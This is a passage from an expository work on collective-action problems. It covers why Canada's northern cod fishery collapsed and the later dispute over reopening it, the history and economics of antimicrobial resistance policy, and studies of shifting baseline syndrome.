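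Canadian scientists estimated that share in two ways. Research vessels towed a net at randomly chosen places every autumn. Commercial trawlers reported how much they caught per hour, and scientists assumed that this catch rate was proportional to the stock. The catch rate is also proportional to the stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model, because each boat catches a fixed fraction *q* of the stock *N*.

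But trawler crews do not fish at random. When cod become scarce, they gather in fewer shoals instead of spreading out thinly, and crews with echo sounders find the shoals that remain. The catch rate then follows the stock to some power *β* that is less than one:

catch rate = *qN*^*β*.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the stock falls by 75 per cent. The catch rate falls to half its earlier level, because the square root of one quarter is one half. Anyone who assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock will think half the fish are left, when only a quarter are. If better equipment has meanwhile doubled *q*, the catch rate will not have changed.

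The power of 0.5 is only an illustration, but sonar measurements show the mechanism in northern cod. Each spring from 1990 to 1992, scientists mapped the shoals migrating towards the coast. The fish were about as densely packed each year, but the shoals took up much less space in 1991 than in 1990, and less again in 1992. A net towed through a shoal would have filled about as quickly as before, even though far fewer fish were left.

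In the early 1980s, the larger problem was that *q*, the share of the stock caught per unit of fishing effort, was rising. Canadian trawlers had rarely fished the northern grounds before 1978, and their crews gradually learned where the cod were and acquired better navigation and fish-finding equipment. Their catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and scientists mistook much of this increase for growth in the stock.

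Harris's panel tested how much the earliest years of data affected its estimate of fishing mortality, *F*, for 1988. *F* is a rate that measures fishing pressure, and a high value means that boats are catching a large share of the stock. The panel estimated *F* from catch rates alone, then repeated the calculation, leaving out those early years one by one.

| First year of catch rates used | Estimated *F* in 1988 |
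|---|---|
| **1978** | 0.34 |
| **1980** | 0.38 |
| **1982** | 0.48 |
| **1985** | 0.57 |

Without the years in which the crews were learning, the catch rates gave the same answer as the surveys, which had also produced an *F* of 0.57. (With data from only 1986 or 1987 onwards the estimate fell to 0.45, but two or three years are too few to rely on.)

### Splitting the difference

The surveys had always given lower stock estimates than the catch rates. Scientists usually chose a figure about midway between the two because, as Baird and his co-authors explain, they had no justification for giving either more weight.

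The surveys were also erratic. Counts were low in 1984 and 1985, when the water was unusually cold, and scientists suspected that the net had missed many fish. The count jumped in 1986, which brought the survey closer to the catch rates and seemed to confirm that the stock was doing well. The 1987 assessment therefore put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, the scientists thought the true figure for 1986 had been about 60 per cent of that, and they dismissed the high count as an anomaly.

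In January 1989, they averaged again. To see what this meant, one can convert *F* into the share of fish that boats catch in a year. If *M* is the rate at which fish die of natural causes, that share is

*F*/(*F* + *M*) × (1 − *e*^−(*F* + *M*)).

The scientists assumed that *M* was 0.2. The shares below apply to fish large enough for the nets to catch easily.

| | *F* | Share caught in a year |
|---|---|---|
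| **Long-term target** | 0.20 | 16% |
| **1988, from trawlers' catch rates** | 0.30 | 24% |
| **1988, average adopted in January 1989** | 0.436 | 32% |
| **1988, from research surveys** | 0.57 | 40% |
| **1988, as estimated in 1992** | 0.72–0.75 | 47–48% |

Averaging two measurements can cancel random errors, but if one measurement is consistently too optimistic, the average keeps half of that error. In this case, the later estimate was higher than both figures.

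CAFSAC admitted in 1990 that it had used the midpoint between the survey and catch-rate estimates, even though the surveys matched the reconstructed stock much better. That year it gave the surveys most of the weight, and its estimate of the stock fell from a million tonnes to about 800,000.

### Why the government did not cut sooner

Most of what went wrong before 1989 was due to weak science. The 1988 quota was no higher than scientists had advised, so a minister who followed their advice would still have allowed far too much fishing. It would have helped to make better use of the existing surveys, which already gave a bleaker picture, and to take the inshore fishers seriously. Harris thought officials might have recognised the fishers' scepticism as a "warning flag" if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working.

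From 1989, fear of job losses mattered more than uncertain stock counts. The minister had a figure of 125,000 tonnes but set the quota at 235,000, explicitly citing jobs as a reason. The fishery supported some 31,000 jobs directly and indirectly, nine tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador, and many coastal towns had no other industry. The federal government licensed the fishers while the province licensed the processing plants, and Harris warned that every licence and loan created pressure for more fish. This was distributive conflict more than free riding, since the people who would lose income from a cut were easy to identify, while the benefits were several years away.

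Given the figures available at the time, the minister's choice was less reckless than it looks now. Scientists had calculated that a catch of 235,000 tonnes would leave the stock about the same size at the end of the year. But they had overestimated the stock, which made the politically easier quota look safe, and a quota that would only just hold the stock steady left no margin for that error.

Following the advice would have left more cod in the sea, but the stock would probably still have shrunk. The 1992 estimate put fishing mortality (*F*) at 0.91 or higher in 1989. On that estimate, boats landing the advised 125,000 tonnes instead of 253,000 would still have caught about 27 per cent of the older fish that year, against a target of 16 per cent.

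#### Were scientists silenced?

The biologists Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich blamed political interference in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (1997), arguing that non-scientific influences had interfered with research in the fisheries department and with how its results reached the public. They wanted an independent body to take over fisheries science. Officials spent the summer of 1997 fending off the accusations, according to *Battle Over Fisheries Policy*, an article from the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

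There is some reason to worry that the advice was not independent. In 1990, CAFSAC showed its draft results to the fishing industry before finishing its recommendations, and met with the industry several more times about northern cod and other stocks. It then offered the government a range of catches, the highest more than twice the lowest. This does not prove that the industry changed the advice, and consulting people who know the fishery can improve an assessment.

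However, suppression cannot explain the 1989 decision, because the minister and the fishers' union both knew about the proposed cut. In Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future?* (2019), a former union employee recalls that the assessment that winter "left no doubt" the stock was in serious decline. The accusation of suppression is more relevant to the later argument over whether the department or the weather was to blame.

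#### Cold water and missing fish

The sea off Newfoundland was exceptionally cold in 1991. Ice remained near the coast well into summer, and the layer of water below 0°C was at or near its largest recorded extent. Bishop and his co-authors thought the stock had shrunk too fast for fishing to be the only cause. The department's current model supports this view, with an estimated peak in natural mortality of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, which would kill about 92 per cent of the fish in a year even without fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, collapsed in 1991.

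Such estimates can overstate the role of natural causes. If a crew throws small cod overboard dead and does not report them, a model may count them as natural deaths. The parliamentary committee's list of causes included discarded fish and under-reported catches. The current model allows for incomplete reporting, but nobody knows exactly how many fish went unrecorded. Hutchings and the biologist Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone caused the collapse.

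The cold probably made the collapse faster and deeper, but the risk of bad ocean conditions is a good reason to leave a wide safety margin, and Canada had left almost none. Boats had been catching nearly half of the larger fish each year, about three times the target, so few older cod were left when conditions worsened. The committee also pointed out that Norway cut its cod quotas dramatically as soon as its scientists saw trouble in the late 1980s, with a much better result.

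### Thirty-two years without a recovery

The government had announced a two-year closure, expecting the stock to recover once fishing stopped. That might have worked in 1986, but ten years later it was no longer enough. Since 1995 natural mortality has averaged 0.47, which means that more than a third of the fish die of natural causes each year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes most of this mortality since 2010 to a shortage of capelin. Fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of the cod a year since 2004.

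The government allowed a small inshore fishery from 1998. Boats landed about 24,000 tonnes over five years, which did more damage than scientists had expected. In March 2003 a committee of federal and provincial politicians from several parties asked the government not to close the fishery until it had a full rebuilding plan. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans supported the request, but the government closed the fishery anyway. Two years later the Standing Committee published its report on the collapse, subtitled "a failure of Canadian fisheries management".

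Limited inshore fishing later resumed under the moratorium. The spawning stock grew, especially between 2010 and 2016, and then stayed at about the same level until 2024.

### The dispute over reopening

In 2023 the department adopted a new assessment method and lowered the limit reference point, the stock size below which it classes a stock as being in the "Critical Zone". These changes put northern cod above the limit, which made a commercial fishery possible.

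In May 2024 officials gave the fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, three options. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, obtained them through a lawsuit and described them in *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024). The officials recommended keeping the restricted inshore fishery, with a maximum catch of 13,000 tonnes. Lebouthillier chose the largest option, an 18,000-tonne commercial fishery that included offshore trawlers, although officials had cautioned that it might increase the risk of the stock returning to the Critical Zone. Political advisers in her office had argued that reopening would be "politically a victory", according to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*.

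Former department scientists accused the government of ignoring its own guidelines (CBC, reproduced in Saving Seafood, 2024). The guidelines require more than 75 per cent certainty that a decision will not push a stock below its limit. The environmental group Oceana Canada (2024) told a parliamentary committee that the decision would hasten the stock's return to the Critical Zone within a few years.

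The union had another reason to object, because the new fishery broke the government's long-standing promise to give the first 115,000 tonnes of Canada's quota to inshore fishers and Indigenous groups. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) responded that coastal communities were the main beneficiaries and that over 90 per cent of the quota was for inshore and Indigenous fishers. By 2026 their share had fallen to 80 per cent, and the offshore fleet had 19 per cent, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*.

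The minister overruled cautious advice in 2024, as in 1989, but by a much smaller margin. The 2024 quota exceeded the recommended catch by 5,000 tonnes, about 1.5 per cent of the spawning stock. In 1989 the difference was 110,000 tonnes, more than a third of the spawning stock as scientists later estimated it.

So far the stock has grown. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the spawning stock at 2.0 times the limit, and the 2026 assessment put it at 2.3 times. The critics' forecast now looks too pessimistic, but this does not make the decision a good one, because the minister could not have counted on capelin becoming more plentiful or natural mortality being unusually low. The ratio also rose partly because the limit fell.

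The quota of 59,000 tonnes for 2026 is easier to defend. The closest scenario in the latest assessment is a total catch of 64,301 tonnes a year, including recreational fishing. At that level, the stock has a 5 per cent chance of being in the Critical Zone in 2029, which is well within the guideline, and a 44 per cent chance of being smaller than today. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) remains concerned, partly because the government also extended recreational fishing, whose catch nobody measures directly, to seven days a week.

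Fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than expected, and scientists still cannot explain why. The low return implies that boats are catching a smaller share of the stock than landings and surveys suggest. This time the department left out the recent tag data instead of taking a midpoint between the conflicting estimates, but its 2025 survey had gaps in one of the stock's three main areas.

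## Antimicrobial resistance: a warning from 1945 and several dilemmas at once

Governments can't suspend antibiotic use until the drugs become effective again, the way Canada closed its cod fishery for thirty-two years. People could eat something other than cod, but a patient with pneumonia needs an antibiotic today. Much of the use that causes resistance also saves lives, so a simple limit on total use, like a catch quota, would be the wrong remedy.

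### How treatment selects resistant microbes

Suppose an infected wound contains a billion bacteria, and ten of them carry a mutation that lets them survive a certain antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the rest, and the patient's immune system usually kills the ten survivors. If the immune system fails and the survivors double every half-hour, there are a billion bacteria again after about thirteen hours, and the drug no longer works on any of them.

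An antibiotic also reaches bacteria that have nothing to do with the illness. A pill for a bladder infection passes through the gut, where it selects for resistant strains among trillions of harmless bacteria. By the early 1960s, research in Japan had shown that resistance genes can move from one species to another, including from harmless bacteria to dangerous ones. Several resistance genes often sit on the same piece of DNA, so a drug can select for resistance to other drugs the patient never took.

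A packet of antibiotics is a private good, but people share the drug's effectiveness. *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2024) classes that effectiveness as a common-pool resource because each use can leave less of it for others. Nobody knows exactly how much one use takes away. Some of the effectiveness can come back, since resistant bacteria may become less common once people stop using a drug, and companies can add to the supply by finding new drugs.

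### What Fleming warned of

Alexander Fleming ended his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (December 1945), by warning about doses that were too small. He said doctors need not worry about an overdose, because the drug was practically non-poisonous. But microbes exposed to amounts that didn't kill them easily became resistant in the laboratory, he explained, and the same thing had occasionally happened in patients.

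Fleming illustrated this with an imaginary Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The streptococci in his throat become resistant, and he infects his wife. She gets pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

The story describes an externality, since Mrs X dies of her husband's carelessness. But Fleming's remedy was a larger dose, while health authorities today mostly want people to take fewer antibiotics. Too small a dose can still breed resistance, but so can a full course the patient never needed, and a longer course exposes gut bacteria to the drug for longer. In 2017 the infectious disease specialist Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that there was little evidence for the standard advice to finish every course.

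Fleming may have foreseen overuse as well. Bill Frankland, a former student, recalled in an interview published by Imperial College London that Fleming predicted it in a lecture in 1936. But Frankland was speaking many decades later, and Fleming's published warnings were about careless individuals. A British Library blog post (2015) quotes Fleming in the *New York Times* in 1945, blaming "the thoughtless person playing with penicillin treatment" for another patient's death.

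The streptococcus behind most bacterial sore throats is still susceptible to penicillin, so Mr X was a poor example. But Fleming's warning soon came true for *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) recounts that researchers had already seen resistant infections in the clinical trials of 1942. Within a few years of the war, most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were resistant, and by the late 1960s more than 80 per cent were, both in and outside hospitals.

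### A quick law and a large exemption

Governments responded quickly at first. Britain's Penicillin Act of 1947 made the drug available only on prescription. The health minister, Aneurin Bevan, told Parliament that the experts he had consulted, including Fleming, all agreed on the danger of resistance. One member objected that it was a "novel step" to control a medicine that was neither poisonous nor dangerous. By 1953, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also made antibiotics prescription-only, partly because of resistance. There was still plenty of misuse. Stewart notes that manufacturers in the 1940s added penicillin to snuff, lozenges, lipstick and toothpaste.

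In 1949, researchers at the American company Lederle found that small regular doses of antibiotics made farm animals grow faster on less feed. The United States licensed these "growth promoters" in 1951 and Britain followed in 1953, six years after the Penicillin Act. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) uses government archives to show that British ministries knew of the risk. Health officials warned that indiscriminate use would produce the resistant germs the act was meant to prevent. Other experts called the risk negligible, and the animal nutritionist Raphael Braude argued that doctors and vets could use other antibiotics if penicillin stopped working. The minister of agriculture privately described the decision as a medical experiment.

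Britain was short of meat and foreign currency, and officials were keener on the new feeds than many farmers, who had seen disappointing trials. It was reasonable in 1953 to expect more antibiotics, since companies were discovering them rapidly. But the plan depended on that pace continuing, and discovery slowed in the late 1960s.

#### The Swann report

By then British bacteriologists could trace resistant strains from farms to people. In 1966 a scientific committee recommended a review of antibiotics in farming and veterinary medicine, but ministries and research councils quarrelled over its scope and delayed any announcement for nine months. Fifteen infants in north-east England then died in an outbreak of resistant gastroenteritis. Nobody had shown that the strains came from farms, but the government could no longer put off the review.

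The committee, led by the molecular biologist Michael Swann, started work in July 1968. During its work, another thirty babies died of resistant gastroenteritis in two Manchester hospitals, which increased the pressure for firm action. The committee reported in November 1969. It could not measure how much farm use harmed people, but it refused to let calls for more research delay action. It recommended a ban on penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters, because doctors needed them. But *Antibiotics in Animal Husbandry*, a study from the Office of Health Economics, suggested that the risk from low-dose growth promoters might be "little more than a theoretical hazard".

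Britain's ban took effect in 1971, and the European Economic Community adopted nearly identical rules. Farm use of antibiotics grew anyway. The report had sharply criticised vets for giving drugs to healthy animals as a precaution, but left their right to prescribe unchanged. A farmer who could no longer buy low-dose penicillin feed could switch to an unbanned growth promoter or get a higher dose of the same penicillin from a vet, who earned a 50 per cent mark-up on the sale.

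Kirchhelle attributes this gap to the way the committee worked. Its two members from agriculture, three vets and two medical scientists looked for a compromise that all their professions could accept. The permanent supervisory committee that Swann wanted got neither money nor power, and the government disbanded it in the early 1980s. This looks much more like distributive conflict than free riding, since each ministry and profession was protecting its own interests.

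### Farms that cut their use

Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, and the European Union did so in 2006. The best-documented experience between those dates is Denmark's. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, a growth promoter closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals need for severe infections. It also capped the profit vets could make from selling drugs, which removed the incentive that had undermined the Swann reforms. Danish farmers voluntarily gave up the last growth promoters by the end of 1999.

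Total antibiotic use in Danish livestock fell by 54 per cent, from 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that the share of *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, resistant to vancomycin-type drugs fell from 73 per cent to 6 per cent in chickens within five years. In pigs the share stayed at about 20 per cent for the first two years. The resistance gene in pigs was linked to a gene for resistance to another antibiotic, tylosin, which farmers were still using. When they used less tylosin, vancomycin resistance fell to 6 per cent in pigs too.

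A 2003 WHO review estimated that the reform added only about 1 per cent to the cost of raising a pig, though vets had to treat more piglets for diarrhoea. The benefit to people is harder to estimate, because scientists still dispute what share of human infections can be traced to farms.

In the Netherlands, vets' prescriptions rose as growth promoters disappeared, much as they had in Britain. The Dutch government then set a target of cutting total antibiotic use on farms by 50 per cent between 2009 and 2013. Each farm had to work with a single vet, and an independent institute compared every farm and vet with others of the same kind. Sales halved by 2012, a year early, and were about 70 per cent lower by 2020. This suggests that measuring total use matters more than banning antibiotics for one purpose, since a farmer can always give a different reason for using the same drug.

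The United States took much longer. The FDA proposed restrictions on penicillin and tetracycline in feed in 1977, but Congress asked for more research and the proposal stalled. In 2013 the agency asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion, and they had done so by January 2017. Sales of these drugs for livestock fell by a third in one year, then rose by 9 per cent the next. Farmers could still use them to prevent disease if a vet agreed. Since 2022 the EU has prohibited routine preventive use, which the Swann report had allowed.

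In 2022, 71 per cent of countries reported no use of growth promoters, according to WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026). Antibiotic use in animals fell by 5 per cent between 2020 and 2022. But the plan cites a projection that farm use could be 29.5 per cent higher in 2040 than in 2019, as more people eat meat.

### A course worth taking that costs more than it gives

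An invented example shows why doctors and patients overuse antibiotics even when they know about resistance. A hundred people see a doctor about a bad cough. Ten have a bacterial infection, and treatment is worth €500 to each of them. The other ninety have a virus, which antibiotics don't affect, but nobody can tell the two groups apart. A course of antibiotics costs €10 and adds enough resistance to cause €60 of harm, nearly all of it to strangers.

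The drug is worth €50 on average to each patient (a one-in-ten chance of €500) and costs €10, so taking it is sensible, with an expected gain of €40. But the same course brings a loss of €20 for society.

Now suppose the doctor can do a test for €15 that identifies the bacterial infections.

| For 100 patients | Benefit to patients | Cost of drugs and tests | Harm from resistance | Total for society |
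|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody treated** | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| **Everybody treated** | €5,000 | €1,000 | €6,000 | −€2,000 |
| **Everybody tested, ten treated** | €5,000 | €1,600 | €600 | +€2,800 |

Testing is best for society, but a patient who pays for the test gains €34 on average instead of €40, while everyone else saves €54. Someone other than the patient therefore has to pay for the test or require it. A ban would be a mistake, because treating the ten patients with bacterial infections is worth €500 and costs society €70.

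Actual overuse is on a similar scale. Weldon and colleagues cite a finding that 43 per cent of antibiotic prescriptions at outpatient visits in the United States in 2015 were inappropriate or had no documented justification. Even mild pressure on doctors can reduce prescribing. In a trial that Michael Hallsworth and colleagues reported in 2016, England's chief medical officer wrote to family doctors at about 800 practices, telling them that their practices prescribed more antibiotics than 80 per cent of others in their area. Over the next six months, these practices prescribed 3.3 per cent less than similar practices that got no letter, a small reduction that cost little more than the postage.

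#### When the harm stays in the building

The example assumes that almost all the harm falls on strangers. A hospital is in a different position, because its patients catch resistant bacteria from one another. If a share *s* of the €60 falls on the hospital's own patients, treating everyone is worth

40 − 60*s*

euros per patient to the hospital, and testing first is worth

34 − 6*s*.

Testing is the better choice when *s* exceeds one ninth, so a hospital that bears just 12 per cent of the harm from its own prescribing has a selfish reason to test.

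The early history of penicillin suggests that the share can be much larger than that. For years after the war, resistant staphylococci were common in hospitals but rare elsewhere. The British bacteriologist Mary Barber tested restrictions on antibiotics within a hospital, but Stewart finds that her work went largely unnoticed. Even individual patients bear some of the harm. Céire Costelloe and colleagues combined 24 studies in 2010 and found that people who had taken an antibiotic were more likely to carry resistant bacteria for up to a year afterward.

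The same is true of countries. In the Netherlands and Denmark, fewer than 3 per cent of *S. aureus* bloodstream infections are resistant to methicillin and related drugs, while in Greece and Romania around a third or more are. Such differences could not last if all countries drew equally on one worldwide stock. A government that reduces overuse and improves hospital hygiene keeps much of the benefit at home, unlike a government that cuts carbon emissions. But borders give only partial protection. The resistance gene NDM-1, which scientists first described in 2008 in a patient who had been treated in India, has since turned up on every inhabited continent.

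The commons comparison fits a patient with a cough well, but it fits a hospital or a health ministry less well. A hospital bears much of the damage from its own overuse of antibiotics, so if it overuses them anyway, the more likely reasons are slow tests, busy doctors and the fear of leaving a dangerous infection untreated.

### Nine problems in one

Weldon and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the commons dilemma, their name for the tragedy of the commons. For each part of the resistance problem, they ask what the shared good is, whether the difficulty is in using or providing it, and what each party gains by cooperating. They identify nine problems, which fall into five kinds.

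| Kind of problem | Where it arises | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Commons dilemma** (one) | Conserving the drugs that still work | Users gain from each use and bear little of the harm |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** (two) | Developing new antimicrobials; developing tests, surveillance tools and other treatments | Everyone waits for someone else to pay |
| **Weakest link** (four) | Access to antimicrobials; access to tests and other treatments; capacity for surveillance; prevention of infection | Some countries cannot afford the minimum on which all depend |
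| **Pure coordination** (one) | Agreeing on common methods of surveillance | Countries collect data that nobody can compare |
| **Stag hunt** (one) | Adopting those methods where the change is expensive | A country may pay to switch and find that others have not |

The count of nine is somewhat arbitrary. The last two rows describe the same task with and without a cost of switching, and someone else could divide the problem into six or twelve. The paper's example of a weakest-link game is also structured like a stag hunt, since a high effort is worthwhile only if the other player makes one too. But the table is still useful for judging remedies. A limit on prescriptions addresses only the first row and can make two of the others worse. It shrinks the market for new drugs, and it can keep antibiotics from people who have no doctor to prescribe them.

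#### Countries without laboratories

In 2025, 104 countries reported data to WHO's surveillance system for resistance and antibiotic use in people, and 157 have contributed to a global database on antibiotics given to animals. *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a statement from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), warned that a shortage of laboratories leaves the places hardest hit by resistance under-represented in global data.

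Patchy testing can also distort estimates of resistance. Suppose ten of a clinic's hundred infections are resistant, but the clinic can afford to send samples to a laboratory only when a first antibiotic has failed. If treatment fails in all ten resistant cases and in five others, the laboratory will find resistance in two thirds of its samples, when the true share is a tenth. This problem differs from the uncertainty over cod because more laboratories would largely fix it, and they are not expensive by the standards of rich countries. Yet in 2025 the British government decided to end the Fleming Fund, a £265 million programme that had built up laboratories and surveillance in Africa and Asia.

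#### People who get no antibiotics

According to a 2016 estimate cited by Weldon and colleagues, 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing drugs could have treated. That is more than four times as many as resistance kills directly. The estimate is old and rough, but lack of access to drugs very probably kills more people than resistance does.

Every boat in an overfished sea does damage by catching more, but many people should be using more antibiotics than they do. This is the most serious difference between the two problems. Weldon and colleagues conclude that antibiotic effectiveness is not yet a global common-pool resource, because so many people lack access to it.

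Poor access also speeds up resistance. Untreated infections spread, and people who can't afford a full course buy a few pills or take substandard ones. Fleming feared similar underdosing from Mr X, but through negligence rather than poverty. A strict prescription rule would stop some of these sales, but in a district without a doctor it would also stop people from getting the right drug.

### Drugs that earn little because doctors save them

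The best use of a new antibiotic is to keep it for patients whom nothing else can cure. This helps the drug stay effective but is financially ruinous for its manufacturer. If a drug costs €1 billion to develop and hospitals give it to 5,000 patients a year for ten years, the company needs €20,000 from each patient just to recover that cost. Older antibiotics, which still work for most people, cost a few euros.

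The American company Achaogen spent about fifteen years developing plazomicin, which the FDA approved in 2018. The drug earned less than $1 million that year, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Most large firms had already left the field. Between 2017 and 2021, only twelve new antibiotics reached the market, and ten belonged to classes to which bacteria already had some form of resistance.

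Governments could pay for development themselves, but each would prefer that another government did. Weldon and colleagues give the example of a volunteer's dilemma in which a good is worth 5 to every player and costs 1 to each player who provides it. A country that pays gets 4 for certain, while a country that waits gets 5 if another country pays and nothing if none does. Waiting is therefore as good on average as paying when there is an 80 per cent chance that another country will pay.

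If countries settle into this balance, the drug is less likely to be funded when there are more potential sponsors. With two countries, each pays with a probability of 80 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance that neither pays and the drug does not appear. With ten, each can rely on nine others and pays with a probability of only 16 per cent, so the chance that nobody pays rises to 17 per cent.

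Public and charitable funds such as CARB-X and GARDP give research grants, known as "push" funding. "Pull" payments reward companies that succeed in developing a drug. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, regardless of how much doctors used them. Under this subscription, the manufacturer earns nothing extra by promoting the drug, and doctors can hold it in reserve without reducing the manufacturer's income. The scheme became permanent in 2024 and now covers the whole United Kingdom, with fees of £5 million to £20 million depending on the drug's value to the health service.

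Britain makes up about 3 per cent of the world economy, and a British fee of £10 million a year is too small by itself. If every country paid in proportion, the total would be roughly £300 million a year, which would be enough to interest a company. A similar American bill, the PASTEUR Act, would have offered $750 million to $3 billion per drug, but Congress had let it lapse three times by January 2025. The British scheme has shown that a health service can pay for a drug without tying the payment to sales. It has not yet shown that the payments lead to new drugs, because the first two it paid for already existed.

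### Hundreds of documents and no treaty

*Waves of attention* (Overton, Fortané and colleagues, 2021) found 248 international and regional policy documents on resistance published between 1945 and 2020, the earliest from 1955. None of them led to a binding worldwide agreement on the careful use of antimicrobials. That record is a little less damning than the total suggests, because 47 of the documents were surveillance reports, 60 were reports of meetings, and only 16 were action plans. Seven were legislation, so some regional bodies did make rules. Steady international attention began in the 1990s and was already falling after 2017, before the Covid pandemic.

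There is no treaty partly because resistance doesn't fit the usual kind of health agreement. Governments have long cooperated against named diseases such as cholera and plague, which they can report and quarantine. Resistance can arise in many species of bacteria, in hospitals, farms and rivers, and it comes from a product that everyone needs. Negotiators also haven't agreed on a limit comparable to a temperature limit or a catch quota.

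The global action plan of 2015 therefore asked countries to write their own plans, which most did, and relied on them to carry these out. The UN declaration of 2024 added targets, including a 10 per cent cut in deaths by 2030. Resistance played a part in 4.95 million deaths in 2019, the baseline year, so the number has to fall to about 4.46 million. The estimate for 2021, 4.71 million, is already about halfway there, but people caught fewer infections other than COVID-19 during the pandemic, so the drop may not last.

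Negotiators also considered a 30 per cent cut in antimicrobial use on farms but dropped it from the final text. The plan that governments approved in May 2026 calls for a reduction in farm use but still sets no figure. The declaration also sets a target for 60 per cent of countries to have funded plans by 2030, up from the one in ten that WHO counted in 2024.

#### Deaths now and in 2050

Resistance directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and 1.14 million in 2021. These estimates include only people who would have lived if their infection had been susceptible to the drugs. The larger estimates, of nearly five million deaths, include everyone who died with a resistant infection and would have lived without any infection.

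A British government review led by the economist Jim O'Neill forecast in 2014 that resistance would kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Campaigners still use the number, although some experts dispute it, according to an account of the review published by Chatham House (2019). Newer projections are much lower. WHO now cites up to 39 million deaths by 2050, an average of about 1.5 million a year from 2025. That is still a very large toll, but a forecast that turns out several times too high makes later warnings easier to dismiss.

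The newer research also found that deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while those among people over 70 rose by more than 80 per cent. Vaccines, clean water and better care prevented many childhood infections, so fewer children needed antibiotics. The fall in child deaths is probably the largest success in the field, though most of the people responsible were working on other problems.

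#### Institutions in 2026

WHO, FAO, the UN Environment Programme and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) now share responsibility for antimicrobial resistance. They have a joint secretariat, and there is also a group of political leaders, a partnership platform and an independent panel on evidence. The 183 members of WOAH (2026) adopted the new global plan two days before WHO's members did.

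None of these bodies can penalise a country that ignores the plan. *From dialogue to progress* (2026), a policy brief from the campaign network ReAct, recommends that governments consider whether they can meet the 2024 targets through voluntary commitments or need a binding agreement. Barrett's model suggests that a demanding treaty would attract few members. A treaty on antibiotics might do somewhat better than one on carbon, because countries keep more of the benefit of their own restraint. It would have to let poor countries use more antibiotics while others use fewer, and rich countries would have to pay for much of the difference.

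## Shifting baselines and attention: how measured change goes unfelt

Patients can feel their own infections, but a rise in the share of infections that resist treatment appears only in laboratory records. Global warming is just as hard to feel, because the world warms by roughly 0.2°C per decade while the temperature outside a house can easily change by 10°C between breakfast and lunch. Scientists can therefore measure a harm accurately for decades before most people notice a change.

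The official numbers for northern cod in the 1980s were wrong. But even when the numbers are right, people tend to judge their surroundings by what they remember, and their memories don't go back very far.

### Each generation's idea of normal

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists take the stocks they find at the start of their careers as the baseline and measure later losses from there. When the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and this lower level becomes the new baseline. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". He later extended the idea to everyone in The Solutions Journal, arguing that each generation judges change against the world it first knew and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations.

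Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year. Over a 30-year career, a fisher sees 45 per cent of it disappear. After three such careers in succession, 84 per cent of the original stock is gone, but no fisher has seen a decline of more than 45 per cent. If the third fisher campaigns to restore the stock they started with, they are asking for only 30 per cent of the original.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. For a study published in 2005, they surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest did. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers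 realised that large species had ever been common.

Some of this gap would appear even if the sea had not changed, because a seventy-year-old fisher has had more chances of an exceptional day and more years in which to see a good site fail. But a longer career is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference.

Young fishers can also mistake a depleted species for one that was always scarce. At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73 per cent of the older fishers who hauled nets from the beach recognised one shark species as overexploited, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare, and people who believe that have no reason to ask for its return.

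Catch records do not always reveal a decline that people have failed to notice. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status*, a study of large fish in a lagoon system in north-western Mexico, found that catches had grown by 225 per cent in 13 years. Yet fishers estimated that the heaviest fish they caught weighed 57 per cent less than four decades earlier. Only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic fall in fish numbers.

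Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction. In 55 of the 64, older people remembered a better environment or noticed more change. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

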